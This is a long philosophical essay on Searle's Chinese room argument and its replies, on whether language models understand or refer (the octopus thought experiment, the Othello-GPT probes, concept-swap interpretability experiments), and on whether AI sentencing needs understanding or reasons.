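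Searle's contrast assumes that once we can explain behaviour without mentioning a mind, we have no reason to believe in one. But neuroscientists might one day explain everything a dog does by describing its neurons, without mentioning what it wants, and few people would conclude that the dog doesn't want its dinner. Searle would say that the dog's neurons cause it to want its dinner, whereas a program can't cause the robot to want anything. He may be right, but the robot example doesn't establish that difference, so he needs a separate argument for it.

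### The other minds reply

People at Yale also asked Searle how he knew that anybody understood Chinese. They said he could judge only by behaviour, so if a computer behaved just as well, he would have to credit it with understanding too.

Searle replied that he was asking what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. The distinction is fair, because evidence for a thing can differ from the thing itself. Smoke is evidence of fire, but fire doesn't consist of smoke, and a stage machine can make smoke without fire. Fluent answers could likewise be good evidence of understanding in people without being what understanding consists in.

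The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Searle's answer may be too short. If visitors from another planet talked to us fluently, we would probably accept that they understood us without first examining their brains. Searle allowed that Martians might have minds made of different stuff. He treated computers differently because he believed we already know that they only process syntax, and that this outweighs anything they say. Someone who doubts the third premise doesn't have this reason to disregard what computers say as evidence of understanding.

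### The luminous room

Churchland and Churchland attacked that premise. They agreed with Searle that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese, and they expected traditional AI to fail because its programs were slow at things that brains do quickly. But they denied that his thought experiment could show that syntax is never enough for semantics. To explain why, they wrote a parallel argument about light that someone might have made soon after 1864, when the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

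| | Chinese room | Luminous room |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | Programs are syntactic | Electricity and magnetism are forces |
| Premise 2 | Minds have semantic contents | The essential property of light is luminance |
| Premise 3 | Syntax alone is not enough for semantics | Forces alone are not enough for luminance |
| Conclusion | Programs are not enough for minds | Electricity and magnetism are not enough for light |

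The critic of Maxwell supports the third premise by describing a man in a dark room who waves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the man is making electromagnetic waves, yet the room remains pitch-black. The critic's conclusion is false, because light does consist of such waves. The room stays dark because the man moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly to produce visible light. The Churchlands thought that Searle had likewise mistaken what he could imagine for what is possible, and that only further research could show whether handling symbols in the right way produces meaning.

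Searle replied that the two cases are not alike. Electromagnetic waves are physical things whose effects scientists can investigate. Symbols considered purely as symbols have no effects except to determine the next step of a program, and further research won't reveal hidden powers in 0s and 1s. He also imagined getting bored in the room and treating the Chinese symbols as chess moves, while someone at the window reads them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the symbols makes one of these readings correct.

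Searle then argued that if the Churchlands meant the program in the abstract, it could not cause anything. If they meant the hardware, it could, but supporters of strong AI say that the hardware doesn't matter.

Searle's choice between an abstract list of symbols and a particular kind of hardware leaves out a third possibility. A program running on a machine is a physical process with a definite pattern of causes and effects, and the same pattern can occur in different materials. A functionalist can say that minds depend on such a pattern. The philosopher Margaret Boden relied on the fact that running programs have effects when she argued that what a program makes a machine do gives the program "a toehold in semantics". The chess example also becomes less convincing if the machine is in a robot, because the symbols that make the robot reach for a hamburger would be hard to read as chess moves.

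The luminous room gives a good reason not to treat the apparent absence of meaning in the Chinese room as proof that symbols can't produce it. It doesn't show that they can, and its inventors didn't claim that it does. Searle's answer relies on a claim about the nature of programs that the Chinese room doesn't establish.

### Whether computation depends on an observer

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), a lecture to other philosophers, Searle said he had been wrong to assume that it is a plain fact whether something is running a program.

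A computer contains physical states, such as two levels of voltage, which engineers have decided to treat as 0 and 1. Other people had suggested building computers out of water pipes, trained pigeons, or cats, mice and cheese. Searle noted that nobody says this about carburettors, because a carburettor has to have a particular physical effect, whereas a computer only has to have states that somebody can label. He argued that, on this definition, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern among its moving molecules must match the program's structure, and that a big enough wall was running every program.

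Searle's Chinese room argument was that syntax does not produce meaning. He later made a separate argument that physics does not produce syntax, because an object has syntax only if somebody interprets it that way. He compared computers with chairs. A rock shaped like a chair isn't a chair until somebody uses it as one. If computation also depends on a user, scientists can't discover that the brain is a computer in the way they discovered that the heart is a pump.

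Searle accepted that a stricter definition of computation would probably exclude the wall. It could require a machine's states to cause one another as the program specifies, including when the input is different. If someone presses another key, a computer running WordStar shows another letter, and the wall does nothing. Searle still thought that even the computer's states would count as computational only if somebody interpreted them that way.

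The argument loses much of its force under the stricter definition. People may choose which patterns to call computation, but their choice doesn't affect whether a machine's states really cause one another in a given pattern. Similarly, the rock in a mountain exists regardless of what people choose to call a mountain. A functionalist who thinks the causal pattern is what matters could accept almost everything Searle said about labels.

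The lecture also creates a difficulty for the original thought experiment. Searle said that a person who consciously follows rules is really following them, whereas a computer only behaves as if it were. The man in the room and the computer are therefore less alike than Searle had suggested in 1980, when he wrote that for the purposes of the Chinese he was simply running the program. This difference makes the man's report less reliable evidence of what happens in the computer, though it doesn't give the computer any understanding.

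### What Searle allowed

Searle's conclusion is narrower than many people suppose. He denied only that anything could think solely because it runs the right program. He counted brains as machines that think, and accepted that a manufactured machine with a nervous system like ours could presumably think too, and that one built on a different chemistry might. In 1990 he said that silicon chips might also work. He even allowed that a digital computer can think, in the trivial sense that the brain thinks and, like almost anything else, can be described as a digital computer.

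One group at Berkeley told Searle that engineers would eventually build devices with whatever causal powers a mind turns out to require. Searle did not object, but said this would no longer be strong AI. He had argued that brains cause minds, so anything else that causes a mind must have powers at least equal to the brain's. Churchland and Churchland asked which powers he meant, since some, such as the power to smell bad when rotting, are irrelevant to having a mind. They cited an artificial retina whose electronic circuits respond to light much as a cat's retina does, without any of the same chemicals. Neither Searle nor anyone else could say which of the brain's powers matter.

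Searle set no limit on what computers can do. He accepted that a computer could simulate the brain's operations, and he criticised people who say that computers may manage arithmetic but will never have a sense of humour or fall in love. In his view, a computer that prints "I love you, Suzy" is no closer to love than one that adds is to understanding numbers. No improvement in performance could therefore count against his argument, and the argument gives no grounds for predicting that a computer will make mistakes.

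Searle's conclusion also doesn't imply that any particular computer lacks understanding. If a program is not enough for understanding, a machine that runs one might still understand because of something else about it, as he believed people do. Searle did say that a programmed computer understands "exactly nothing", but to establish this for an ordinary computer, he needed the further premise that nothing else in it could produce a mind. In 1990 he considered whether computers might give off consciousness as they give off heat. He called the idea scientifically out of the question, but acknowledged that the Chinese room was not supposed to refute it.

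## Whether the Chinese room argument applies to language models

Schank's team wrote an outline of what happens in a restaurant for their program to consult. Nobody writes such an outline for a language model. Any ability it has to handle a story about a burned hamburger comes from training on an enormous amount of text.

A language model also works on different material from Schank's program. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and the model turns each token into a vector, a list that may contain thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a series of layers, each of which changes them by multiplication, addition and a few other fixed operations, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. The model computes its prediction from the last vector. A programmer could point to the part of Schank's script that stood for paying the bill, but the developers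 of a language model may not know how, or whether, it represents paying.

### The man with the numbers

Searle could adapt the room to a language model by filling the rule book with billions of numbers and English instructions for multiplying and adding them. The man would look up the numbers for each Chinese character, do the arithmetic, roll dice to choose among the likely next characters and hand one out. He would still understand no Chinese. It would make no difference that a training procedure had produced the numbers, because he would follow the instructions in the same way. Vectors wouldn't help him either, since he handles numerals only by their shapes and couldn't tell from the arithmetic which ones relate to hamburgers. Searle made much the same argument about neural networks in 1990.

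A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly that many multiplications to produce each token. If the man in the Chinese room did one multiplication per second, each token would take him over 3,000 years. The Churchlands would say that nobody should trust an intuition about a room this slow, and Searle would say that working faster would not add meaning.

Searle's argument applies to language models as well as it did to Schank's programs, and it has the same gap, because the man's ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that the whole system understands nothing. But language models learn their rules from text instead of having programmers write them, which gives both sides something new to argue about. The people who wrote that text were mostly talking about real things, and training may have built structures inside the model that nobody designed.

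### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Bender and Koller argue that no system can learn meaning from text alone. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how B will answer A. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

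The octopus manages small talk well. Then A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks B how it went. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!", which B often said in reply to similar messages. A may accept this, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has some sticks and begs for advice on making a weapon. The octopus can't help her.

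The argument behind the story depends on how Bender and Koller define meaning. Form is whatever one can observe of language, such as marks on a page. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, which they write as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker can use it to communicate. Understanding is getting from e to i. A system trained only on text is given many examples of e but none of i, so they concluded that it cannot learn how the two are paired.

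Searle's room passes every test, whereas Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on form to fail a sensitive enough one. A system's performance can therefore count against their argument but not against his. They gave GPT-2, a language model from 2019, a plea for help from someone chased by a bear, and it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. Bender and Koller had written that more text would not help, because people always have new things to say and the octopus in their thought experiment would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This assumes that a system without meaning can only memorise, but a model that computes good answers to new questions is doing more than memorising.

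Bender and Koller assumed too quickly that the form of language contains no information about anything outside it. In one of their examples, a model learns from all the Java programs on a public website, without seeing any of them run, and must then run one. Colleagues pointed out that such code includes tests that state the correct output for a given input. Bender and Koller accepted this but replied that the developer would have to equip the model to recognise the tests. Ordinary text contains similar clues, such as a recipe followed by readers' complaints about the cake, and a model being trained to predict the complaints doesn't need anyone to label them.

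Bender and Koller acknowledged that if models trained on separate texts in two languages learned to translate accurately between them, this would seem to count against their conclusion. They then suggested that such a result might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. That is a possible view, but anyone who explains every success this way no longer predicts what models will fail to do, and is left with Searle's claim that correct output doesn't show understanding, without the thought experiment he used to support it.

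In its strict form, Bender and Koller's argument concerns models trained only to predict text. They allowed that photographs or records of successful conversations might teach a model some meaning. The argument now covers fewer systems than it once did, because companies also train most chatbots on human ratings of their answers, and many on pictures.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, think Bender and Koller's mistake was to treat the training text as bare form. Suppose that ants at a picnic leave tracks that happen to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, a logic student, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has only heard of Peano from a very short article. Gödel proved the result, so Luke has said something false about Peano. His word "Peano" therefore refers to the mathematician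 Giuseppe Peano, whereas the ants' tracks refer to nobody.

Luke's beliefs can't explain why his word "Peano" refers to Peano, because the only substantive thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel instead. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a word's reference depends largely on its history. Luke got the name through a chain of speakers and writers that leads back to Peano. Similarly, someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms when she says "elm", because she uses the word as the people around her do.

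Text about Peano has the same history whether a person or a language model learns from it, so never having met Peano or touched an apple does not by itself stop a model's words from referring to them. According to Mandelkern and Linzen, reference depends on whether the model belongs to the community that uses the words. They do not claim to have a decisive argument that it does.

Kripke said that a hearer must intend to use a name for the same person as the speaker did, so exposure to the name is not enough. In his example, someone who hears "Napoleon" and likes it as a name for a pet aardvark has not referred to the emperor. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, build on this point. If Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", her intention determines whether "bat" means the animal or the sports equipment. They argue that a model has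 no such intentions, so nothing determines what its sentences mean, though readers can still learn truths from them.

Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated the objection. They argue that children refer to things without thinking about reference or speech communities, so the intention required must be slight, and they leave open whether a model could have it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that even a slight intention requires some internal state that distinguishes the two meanings of "bat", and that a model encodes the word as the same vector for both meanings. That is true of the vector that enters the first layer, but later layers mix in the surrounding words, so the vectors for "bat" in a sentence about cricket and in one about caves can differ. This difference may not amount to an intention, but it removes one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's reasons for ruling one out.

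A follower of Searle can accept all of this and still say that a model's words have only derived intentionality, like the word "Peano" in a printed encyclopedia. Mandelkern and Linzen's own example supports this reply, because Luke refers to Peano while knowing almost nothing about him. If reference requires so little knowledge, showing that a model's words refer doesn't show that the model understands them.

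### A board nobody described

Another reply to the octopus argument is to look for what a model has learned about the things its text describes. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) does this with Othello, a world small enough for researchers to know completely. Two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a player who traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of her own flips the trapped discs to her colour.

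The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games. Each game was a list of squares in the order that players had filled them. The model received no rules and no picture of a board, only a different token for each of the 60 possible moves. After training, the move it ranked most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. It had not memorised the games. When the researchers removed all games starting with one particular opening move from the training data, which excluded a quarter of all possible games, the error rate on games outside that data was still only 0.02%.

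To find out how the model did this, the researchers trained probes, small programs that predict the state of each square from the model's vectors. At the best layer, a probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while a probe on an untrained copy of the model got about 26% wrong. This shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

So they altered the vectors in the middle of a calculation, until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and checked which moves the model predicted. If the model used its internal board, it should now predict legal moves for the altered board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the test with a simpler method. They had found that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather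 than whether it is black or white. A probe for this classified 99.6% of squares correctly. They could flip a disc by adding just one vector to the model's own.

| Change to the internal board | Average errors with no alteration | Average errors after the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The model's predictions followed the altered board with almost no errors, where an error is predicting a move that is illegal on that board or missing a legal one. The original experiment had worked even with boards that no legal game could produce.

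The internal board doesn't explain everything the model does. Late in a game, the model often computes the legal moves before the layer where its whole internal board is correct. Nanda and colleagues suspect that it also has simpler shortcuts for a nearly full board.

This is strong evidence that predicting from form can involve more than memorising patterns. A follower of Searle can accept that and still deny that the internal board is about Othello. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure, but many things can share a structure. If 64 lamps on a wall switched on, off and between two colours by the same rules, the same vectors would map the lamps just as well. Mandelkern and Linzen might answer that the training games came from Othello, not lamps, although a computer generated most of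 them at random. The board's meaning would then depend on where the training games came from, and Searle would again call that meaning derived.

Othello also suits the experiment unusually well, because a list of moves determines the position of every disc. The phrase "lives alone with two children", by contrast, leaves out nearly everything about a family.

### Swapping a spider for an ant

Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have since done similar experiments on full-sized language models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the concepts that a model has ready to put into words, including those it never prints.

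Their method, the Jacobian lens, estimates which words a vector tends to make the model say. Let h be the vector at some layer and h_final a vector in the last layer, at the same point in the text or later. The researchers calculate

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

which is the average effect of a small change in h on h_final, taken over a thousand passages of text. Multiplying h by J and applying the model's usual final step gives a ranked list of words. Averaging matters because it picks out what a vector generally disposes the model to say, beyond its effect on the passage at hand.

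Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answers 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens detects it in the middle layers. When the researchers swapped only the "spider" part of the vectors for an "ant" part, the answer changed to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated middle step, this kind of swap produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

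The "spider" vector might partly encode "8", so the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the numbers directly. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then works out how many legs it has.

The model can also use the same internal concept for several purposes. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the vectors, the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In a wider test with countries, months, animals and numbers, the answer that matched the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 attempts, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. The swap worked best for countries and worst for numbers.

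In one example, the researchers asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"), and it answered 大 ("big"). In the middle layers, the lens showed the English word "big". When the researchers replaced it with "long", the model's answer changed to 长 ("long"). The model's answer therefore depends on an intermediate representation that Chinese and English share, whereas the rules in Searle's story lead from one Chinese character to another with no intermediate step related to size.

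The model does some things without using these concepts. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the concept "Spanish" inside the model with "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The researchers compare this to the difference between what people do automatically and what they can report and reason about.

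The evidence is limited because Anthropic was studying its own models, many swaps failed, and the lens finds only concepts that the model can express in a single token. *J-Space*, an explainer published on Hugging Face, reproduces a small example on an open model, so the method isn't confined to Claude.

These results make it hard to accept Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model has no memories about places such as a New York neighbourhood and stores only facts about which tokens go together. An internal state that yields a country's capital, language and continent does much of what a memory of that country does. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could still argue that such a state isn't a communicative intention.

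A better reply for Searle's follower is that the researchers have linked symbols only to other symbols. They call the vector "spider" because they built the lens to find vectors that lead to the word "spider". If the man in the room were given the same list of numbers, he wouldn't know that it had anything to do with an animal. On this view, the English "big" inside the model is no more connected to actual size than the Chinese 大 is, and it looks like an explanation only to readers who know English.

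Searle's later claim that computation depends on an observer doesn't help here, since relabelling the molecules in a wall wouldn't make the wall print 6. His only remaining objection is that causes of this kind could never amount to meaning, and the Chinese room provides no separate argument for that.

### The case against, in its current form

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models form no beliefs and have no model of the world. They describe text generation as a random walk on a graph. In this description, each token is a point, the model's probabilities connect the points, and an answer is the path the walk happens to take. Nothing in this process is directed at truth, so false statements are as normal an output as true ones.

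Language models do produce words one after another with some probability, but this proves little, because the same description fits a person typing a letter. The experiments with Othello and spiders are about how the model computes those probabilities. A model could keep perfect track of a board and still choose its next move at random from the probabilities it computed.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also compare human judgement with a language model's output in seven respects: grounding, parsing, experience, motivation, causality, metacognition and value. Some of these "fault lines" are firmer than others. A model has no childhood, no body to protect and nothing to lose if it is wrong. Those differences are close to Weizenbaum's reasons for calling a computer's intelligence alien, and they remain even if the model computes with vectors instead of symbols.

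The claims about causality and metacognition are easier to challenge. The paper holds that models only pick up correlations and entirely lack any means of monitoring themselves. It cites studies in which models did much worse on unfamiliar causal questions, which is good evidence that they are weak at causal reasoning but doesn't show that they can't do it at all. Gurnee and colleagues also report signs of self-monitoring. For instance, when they told a model not to think of something and it failed, the lens showed the word "damn". This is only suggestive, since the model could have learned from novels that people swear when they slip up, but it is some reason to doubt that models entirely lack self-monitoring.

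The paper calls the resulting danger Epistemia, a condition in which plausible language takes the place of checking whether something is true. It says the condition persists even when the answers are correct, because the user gets a conclusion without doing the work of forming a justified belief. This is Weizenbaum's worry about the illusion of understanding, and it doesn't depend on the paper's claim that language models lack world models, because a user can skip the checking just as easily when the system understands the question.

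Lucy Suchman, who has written about conversation between people and machines since the 1980s, returns to ELIZA in *Why Computers Still Can't Chat* (2026). She argues that the important differences between humans and machines have persisted through every change of technique. People make themselves understood together, as they go along, in an open world they share. In her view, this ability cannot be reduced to digital input, which is all a computer can take in.

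For example, a claimant at a benefits office says that she lives alone. The official glances at the man's coat over her arm, and she laughs and explains that it is her late father's. Neither of them planned this exchange, and a transcript would omit the glance that started it. A camera might capture the glance, but only if the designers had decided in advance that the system needed a camera and where to point it.

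How much this shows depends on how much a conversation relies on a shared world. Two people texting from different places usually understand each other. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a more extreme case, Izzy, who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber with only a text screen and somehow learns to use it competently. They think most of us would accept that his words refer to things outside the chamber. Suchman could answer that nobody would learn to talk that way. Bender and Koller cite research that gives her some support, in which Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. But language models learn to produce fluent text without anyone to talk to, so the findings about children may not apply to them.

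Suchman says she aims to demystify these systems and draw attention to the people and economic interests responsible for their effects, rather than to belittle what the systems can do. She can therefore welcome a good deal of evidence about their abilities. Her title is harder to defend than her argument, because people chat with computers all the time in the everyday sense of "chat".

### Two senses of understanding

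Much of this dispute arises because "understand" has two senses. In the functional sense, someone understands a story about a restaurant if she can use the information in it to answer new questions, spot what doesn't fit, and work out what would have happened if the hamburger had been good. In the conscious sense, she also grasps what the story is about, as Searle does in his thought experiment when he reads it in English but not when he matches Chinese characters. Gurnee and colleagues similarly distinguish access consciousness, the availability of information for reasoning, action and speech, from phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. They present evidence about the functional side and take no position on how it relates to experience.

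Searle and the people who cite the spider experiment against him disagree less than they seem to, because they use "understanding" in different senses. Searle stipulated that the room would answer like a native speaker, which grants it much of what functional understanding requires. When he said that he understood no Chinese, he was reporting what he was conscious of. The spider experiment, in which a swap changes the answer from 8 to 6, can't contradict that report, and the report doesn't show that a model is unable to reason about spiders. Weizenbaum's remark in 1967 that his program understood people was also about function.

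The distinction does not reconcile Quattrociocchi and colleagues with Gurnee and colleagues. Whether a model keeps track of causes or monitors its own errors is a question about function, which further experiments can answer. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained on text would eventually make errors that reveal its lack of understanding. That prediction is also about function, and experiments can test it.

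Reference is a separate question from understanding in either sense. Luke's word refers to Peano even though Luke could answer hardly any questions about him. Philosophers can therefore disagree about what a model's words refer to even if they agree on everything it can do and on whether it is conscious.

The disagreement between Searle and the functionalists also remains, in a narrower form. Both sides could agree on everything a system can do and still disagree about whether doing it amounts to understanding meanings as people do. None of the experiments was designed to settle this, and it isn't clear what experiment could.

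Functional understanding has the advantage that it can vary in degree and by subject. The swaps that worked well for countries often failed for numbers, perhaps because the model handles small numbers differently, or only because the lens doesn't detect them. A model's ability to answer questions about spiders is poor evidence of whether it understands benefit claims.

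## Whether a sound decision requires understanding and reasons

Suppose Searle was right that no computer understands anything merely by running a program. A critic who concludes that a sentencing program will therefore pass bad sentences must also assume that whatever doesn't understand a case will decide it badly. The conclusion that a court should not use the program requires a different premise, that nothing should decide a case without understanding it, however good its decisions are.

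### Deciding well without understanding

If understanding means conscious understanding, the Chinese room is a counterexample to the first premise. If the people outside handed in the papers of a criminal case, the man inside would return as good a sentence as a Chinese-speaking judge would pass, without knowing that anyone had committed a crime.

The premise is more plausible if understanding means the functional kind, which includes coping with new and unusual cases. An example from Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* helps to explain why. According to an essay in the London Review of Books, Smith compared a map of the islands in Georgian Bay, Ontario, with an aerial photograph. The map gives every island a clear outline. The photograph also shows the land under the water, so it is hard to say where each island ends, or even how many there are. Smith argued that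 the separate, well-defined objects we reason about are an achievement of our intelligence, and that engineers can't take them for granted when they build artificial intelligence.

A benefits form can leave out facts that matter to the decision. It may have a box for "lives alone" but no place to record that a claimant's adult son sleeps at her flat three nights a week. An official who knows this and understands why the rule exists can see that the box fits the household badly, but a program that receives only the tick cannot.

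Smith's example is mainly an objection to programs that reason from hand-written rules and categories. He thought machine learning had succeeded partly because it doesn't need to start from well-defined concepts. The example is therefore a reason to expect mistakes from rule-based programs and to test machine-learning programs on awkward cases.

Research on Babylon Health, an app that advised patients whether to see a doctor, suggests that a program can make better diagnoses when it is better at working out what causes what. This ability is part of functional understanding, and the program did not have to be conscious to gain it. The company's researchers studied a network of probabilities that linked diseases, symptoms and risk factors. According to the London Review of Books, such a network might infer from a patient's chest pain that he could be obese, and from obesity that he could have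 diabetes, although diabetes was not a plausible explanation of the pain. The researchers then had the program calculate, for each possible disease, how the symptoms would change if the patient did not have it. Its diagnoses became significantly more accurate, especially in cases that doctors found difficult.

Someone who objects to a program that already performs well must rely on the second premise or on another requirement that good results don't meet. Searle's later work on rationality suggests one.

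### The gap between reasons and choice

In *Rationality in Action* (2001), Searle attacked what he called the Classical Model, the view that beliefs and desires cause rational actions and that reason works out how to get what a person already wants. Searle's *The Classical Model of Rationality and its Weaknesses* (2002) traces this tradition to Aristotle and describes mathematical decision theory as its most sophisticated form.

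Searle objected that a person making up her mind has to suppose that her beliefs and desires haven't already settled what she will do. He called this "the gap". A judge may find good reasons in a file for both a fine and jail, and she doesn't experience either set of reasons as compelling her. Tuomela (2002), in a review of *Rationality in Action*, explains that Searle found similar gaps between deciding and starting to act, and between starting and finishing. The judge might decide on jail and then lose her nerve in court. In a free and rational action, Searle wrote, "all effective reasons are made effective by the agent", who chooses which ones to act on.

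A program doesn't seem to choose which considerations will count. Its output follows from its input, its stored numbers and perhaps a random draw. A follower of Searle could conclude that a sentencing program never really decides anything, however good its sentences are.

Douglass, in another review of *Rationality in Action*, doubts that anyone experiences the gap. We never experience an event as fully determined by its causes, so it is hard to see how we could notice when such causes are absent. A person who has to choose may just feel nervous. Tuomela thinks that when someone does what she intended, her beliefs, desires and intention together were a sufficient cause of that particular action. She controlled the action by monitoring it, which doesn't require a break in the chain of causes.

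According to the course notes *Searle, Chapter One, The Classical Model & Its Weaknesses*, Searle accepted that we could feel a gap without there being one in the brain. If there is no gap, the judge's brain determines her choice much as the program's numbers determine its output, and she differs from the program in feeling that she could have chosen otherwise. If there is a gap, something still has to select one of the open alternatives. It can't be chance, because Searle denied that a rational agent's choices are random, and if chance were enough, a language model with a random draw would also qualify.

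It is also unclear why a defendant should care about the gap. Douglass quotes Searle, who defines rationality in action as what enables creatures with conscious selves to "produce better actions than would be produced by random behavior", instinct or impulse. If the purpose of deliberation is to produce better actions, a program that produced better sentences without deliberating would serve that purpose too.

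Searle's account of obligations gives the defendant another reason to care whether a judge or a program sentences him. In Searle's example, a man orders a beer, drinks it and gets the bill. It would be absurd for him to refuse to pay because he has no desire to, since by ordering the beer he gave himself a reason to pay, whatever he wants now. Searle thought that statements also create commitments, because anyone who asserts something takes on the task of justifying it. On this view, a judge who tells the careless driver that he deserves two months in jail owes him a defence of that claim, but a program that prints the same words has no such obligation.

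Douglass suggests that an assertion may not be enough to create a commitment, and that commitment may also depend on customs such as keeping promises. If so, those customs could change to include machines. A railway has to honour the tickets its machines print, although the machines have promised nothing. A court could similarly undertake to defend whatever its program prints, but it could do so honestly only if someone at the court knew of a good defence.

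### Betting a life against a dollar

Searle also denied that weighing values is a calculation over fixed preferences. Decision theory starts from an agent's preference ordering, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* defines as the ordering of options that results from her preferences between each pair. If her preferences about gambles also meet certain conditions, a theorist can represent them with numbers called utilities. The rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying each possible outcome's utility by its probability and adding the results.

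Searle offered a bet as a counterexample. In the version in the course notes, no odds should persuade us to bet our children's lives against the chance of winning a "loony", the Canadian dollar coin. Let g be the value of the dollar to a parent, L the badness of losing the child, and p the probability of losing the bet. Taking the bet has an expected utility of

(1 − p)g − pL

which is positive whenever p is smaller than g / (g + L). If the child's death is a billion times as bad as the dollar is good, the parent should accept at anything better than about one chance in a billion of losing. A larger L makes the acceptable risk smaller, but never zero. Searle thought that a rational parent would refuse at any odds.

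If a theorist made L infinite, no ordinary benefit would justify any risk to the child, and the parent could never drive her to buy an ice cream. Parents make such trips all the time, accepting a small but real risk of a fatal crash for a trivial gain, and few people would call them irrational. Searle's defenders could answer that the gambler is staking the child's life on a bet, while a careful driver isn't staking it on anything. That is a plausible moral difference, but a decision theorist can include it by counting "having gambled with my child" as a bad outcome in itself. The theory then fits the parent's refusal, but it becomes so flexible that hardly any choice could count against it.

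The example therefore doesn't refute decision theory, and it shows even less about computers. A programmer can write a rule that forbids bets that put a life at stake, and the program will follow it more reliably than a tired or desperate parent.

Searle had a stronger argument when he said that reasons normally conflict, and that the task of rationality is to decide between them. The judge who has to weigh the cyclist's injury against the mother's need for care may have no preference between a fine and jail until she has thought about this driver. A program trained on past sentencing decisions already contains a ranking of such considerations before the driver comes to court. Tuomela thinks hardly any philosopher now holds the full Classical Model, so Searle may have been attacking a straw man. But his description of the model fits a trained program better than it fits most philosophers'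 accounts of people.

### The syntax monster

A different requirement concerns the reasons behind a ruling. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Afrouzi (2024) argues that even if AI judges could one day write rulings that nobody can tell apart from a human judge's, those rulings would still be defective.

Afrouzi takes up the philosopher Daniel Dennett's example of Martians who are such good physicists that they can predict, days ahead, the ink marks on the paper tape that reports closing share prices. They do this by tracking particles, without noticing that there are brokers or bids. Afrouzi adds a syntax monster, which predicts new texts from patterns in old ones. He imagines one universe where a Martian's method never fails and another where the monster's never fails, so each can predict every ruling word for word. The people in each universe let their predictor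 take over as judge.

Suppose one of these judges rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and somebody asks why. The Martian's truthful answer would be that particles were arranged so that the court's printer would have printed this order if a human had been judging. The monster would say that certain characters occur in certain patterns in other documents. Neither answer gives a reason why Tom ought to pay. A human judge who could say only that she had missed lunch would not give one either, and Afrouzi thinks Tom could reasonably leave "with a chuckle".

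His argument about AI has four steps:

1. In any desirable legal system, judges should base their decisions on reasons that at least try to show why the result ought to be so.
2. AI systems of the current kind base their outputs on correlations, and perhaps on causal inferences, however much engineers improve them.
3. Correlations and causes don't even try to show why a result ought to be so.
4. Therefore such systems don't decide as judges should, even when their rulings match human ones exactly.

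A rationale, in the ordinary sense, is whatever reasons someone offers to justify a decision. Afrouzi also requires that the decision was really based on those reasons, but he doesn't require the reasons to be good. A judge who mechanically applies a pointless rule meets his standard, and so does a tyrant who acts on a whim. He also limits the requirement to certain jobs. For example, the monster could replace an economist who forecasts the market, since the economist relies on correlations anyway.

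Afrouzi says the Chinese room is irrelevant to his argument. He is willing to assume that the monster fully understands its rulings, and that computers may become conscious. If he is right, critics of AI judges don't need to settle whether computers can understand.

### Whether a program can have reasons

One objection is that the neurons in a human judge's brain don't try to justify anything either. Afrouzi replies that neurons should be compared to the electrical activity in a computer's circuits, and the judge's reasoning to the program's statistical processing. He adds that algorithms can be reduced to what happens in the circuits, whereas most philosophers deny that reasoning can be reduced to what happens in neurons. He says justification happens "at the level of conscious human reasoning".

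If reasons can exist at a higher level in a brain, a critic will ask why they can't exist at a higher level in a program. Afrouzi can answer that only conscious reasoning counts, but his argument would then depend on whether computers are conscious, which he had promised to leave open.

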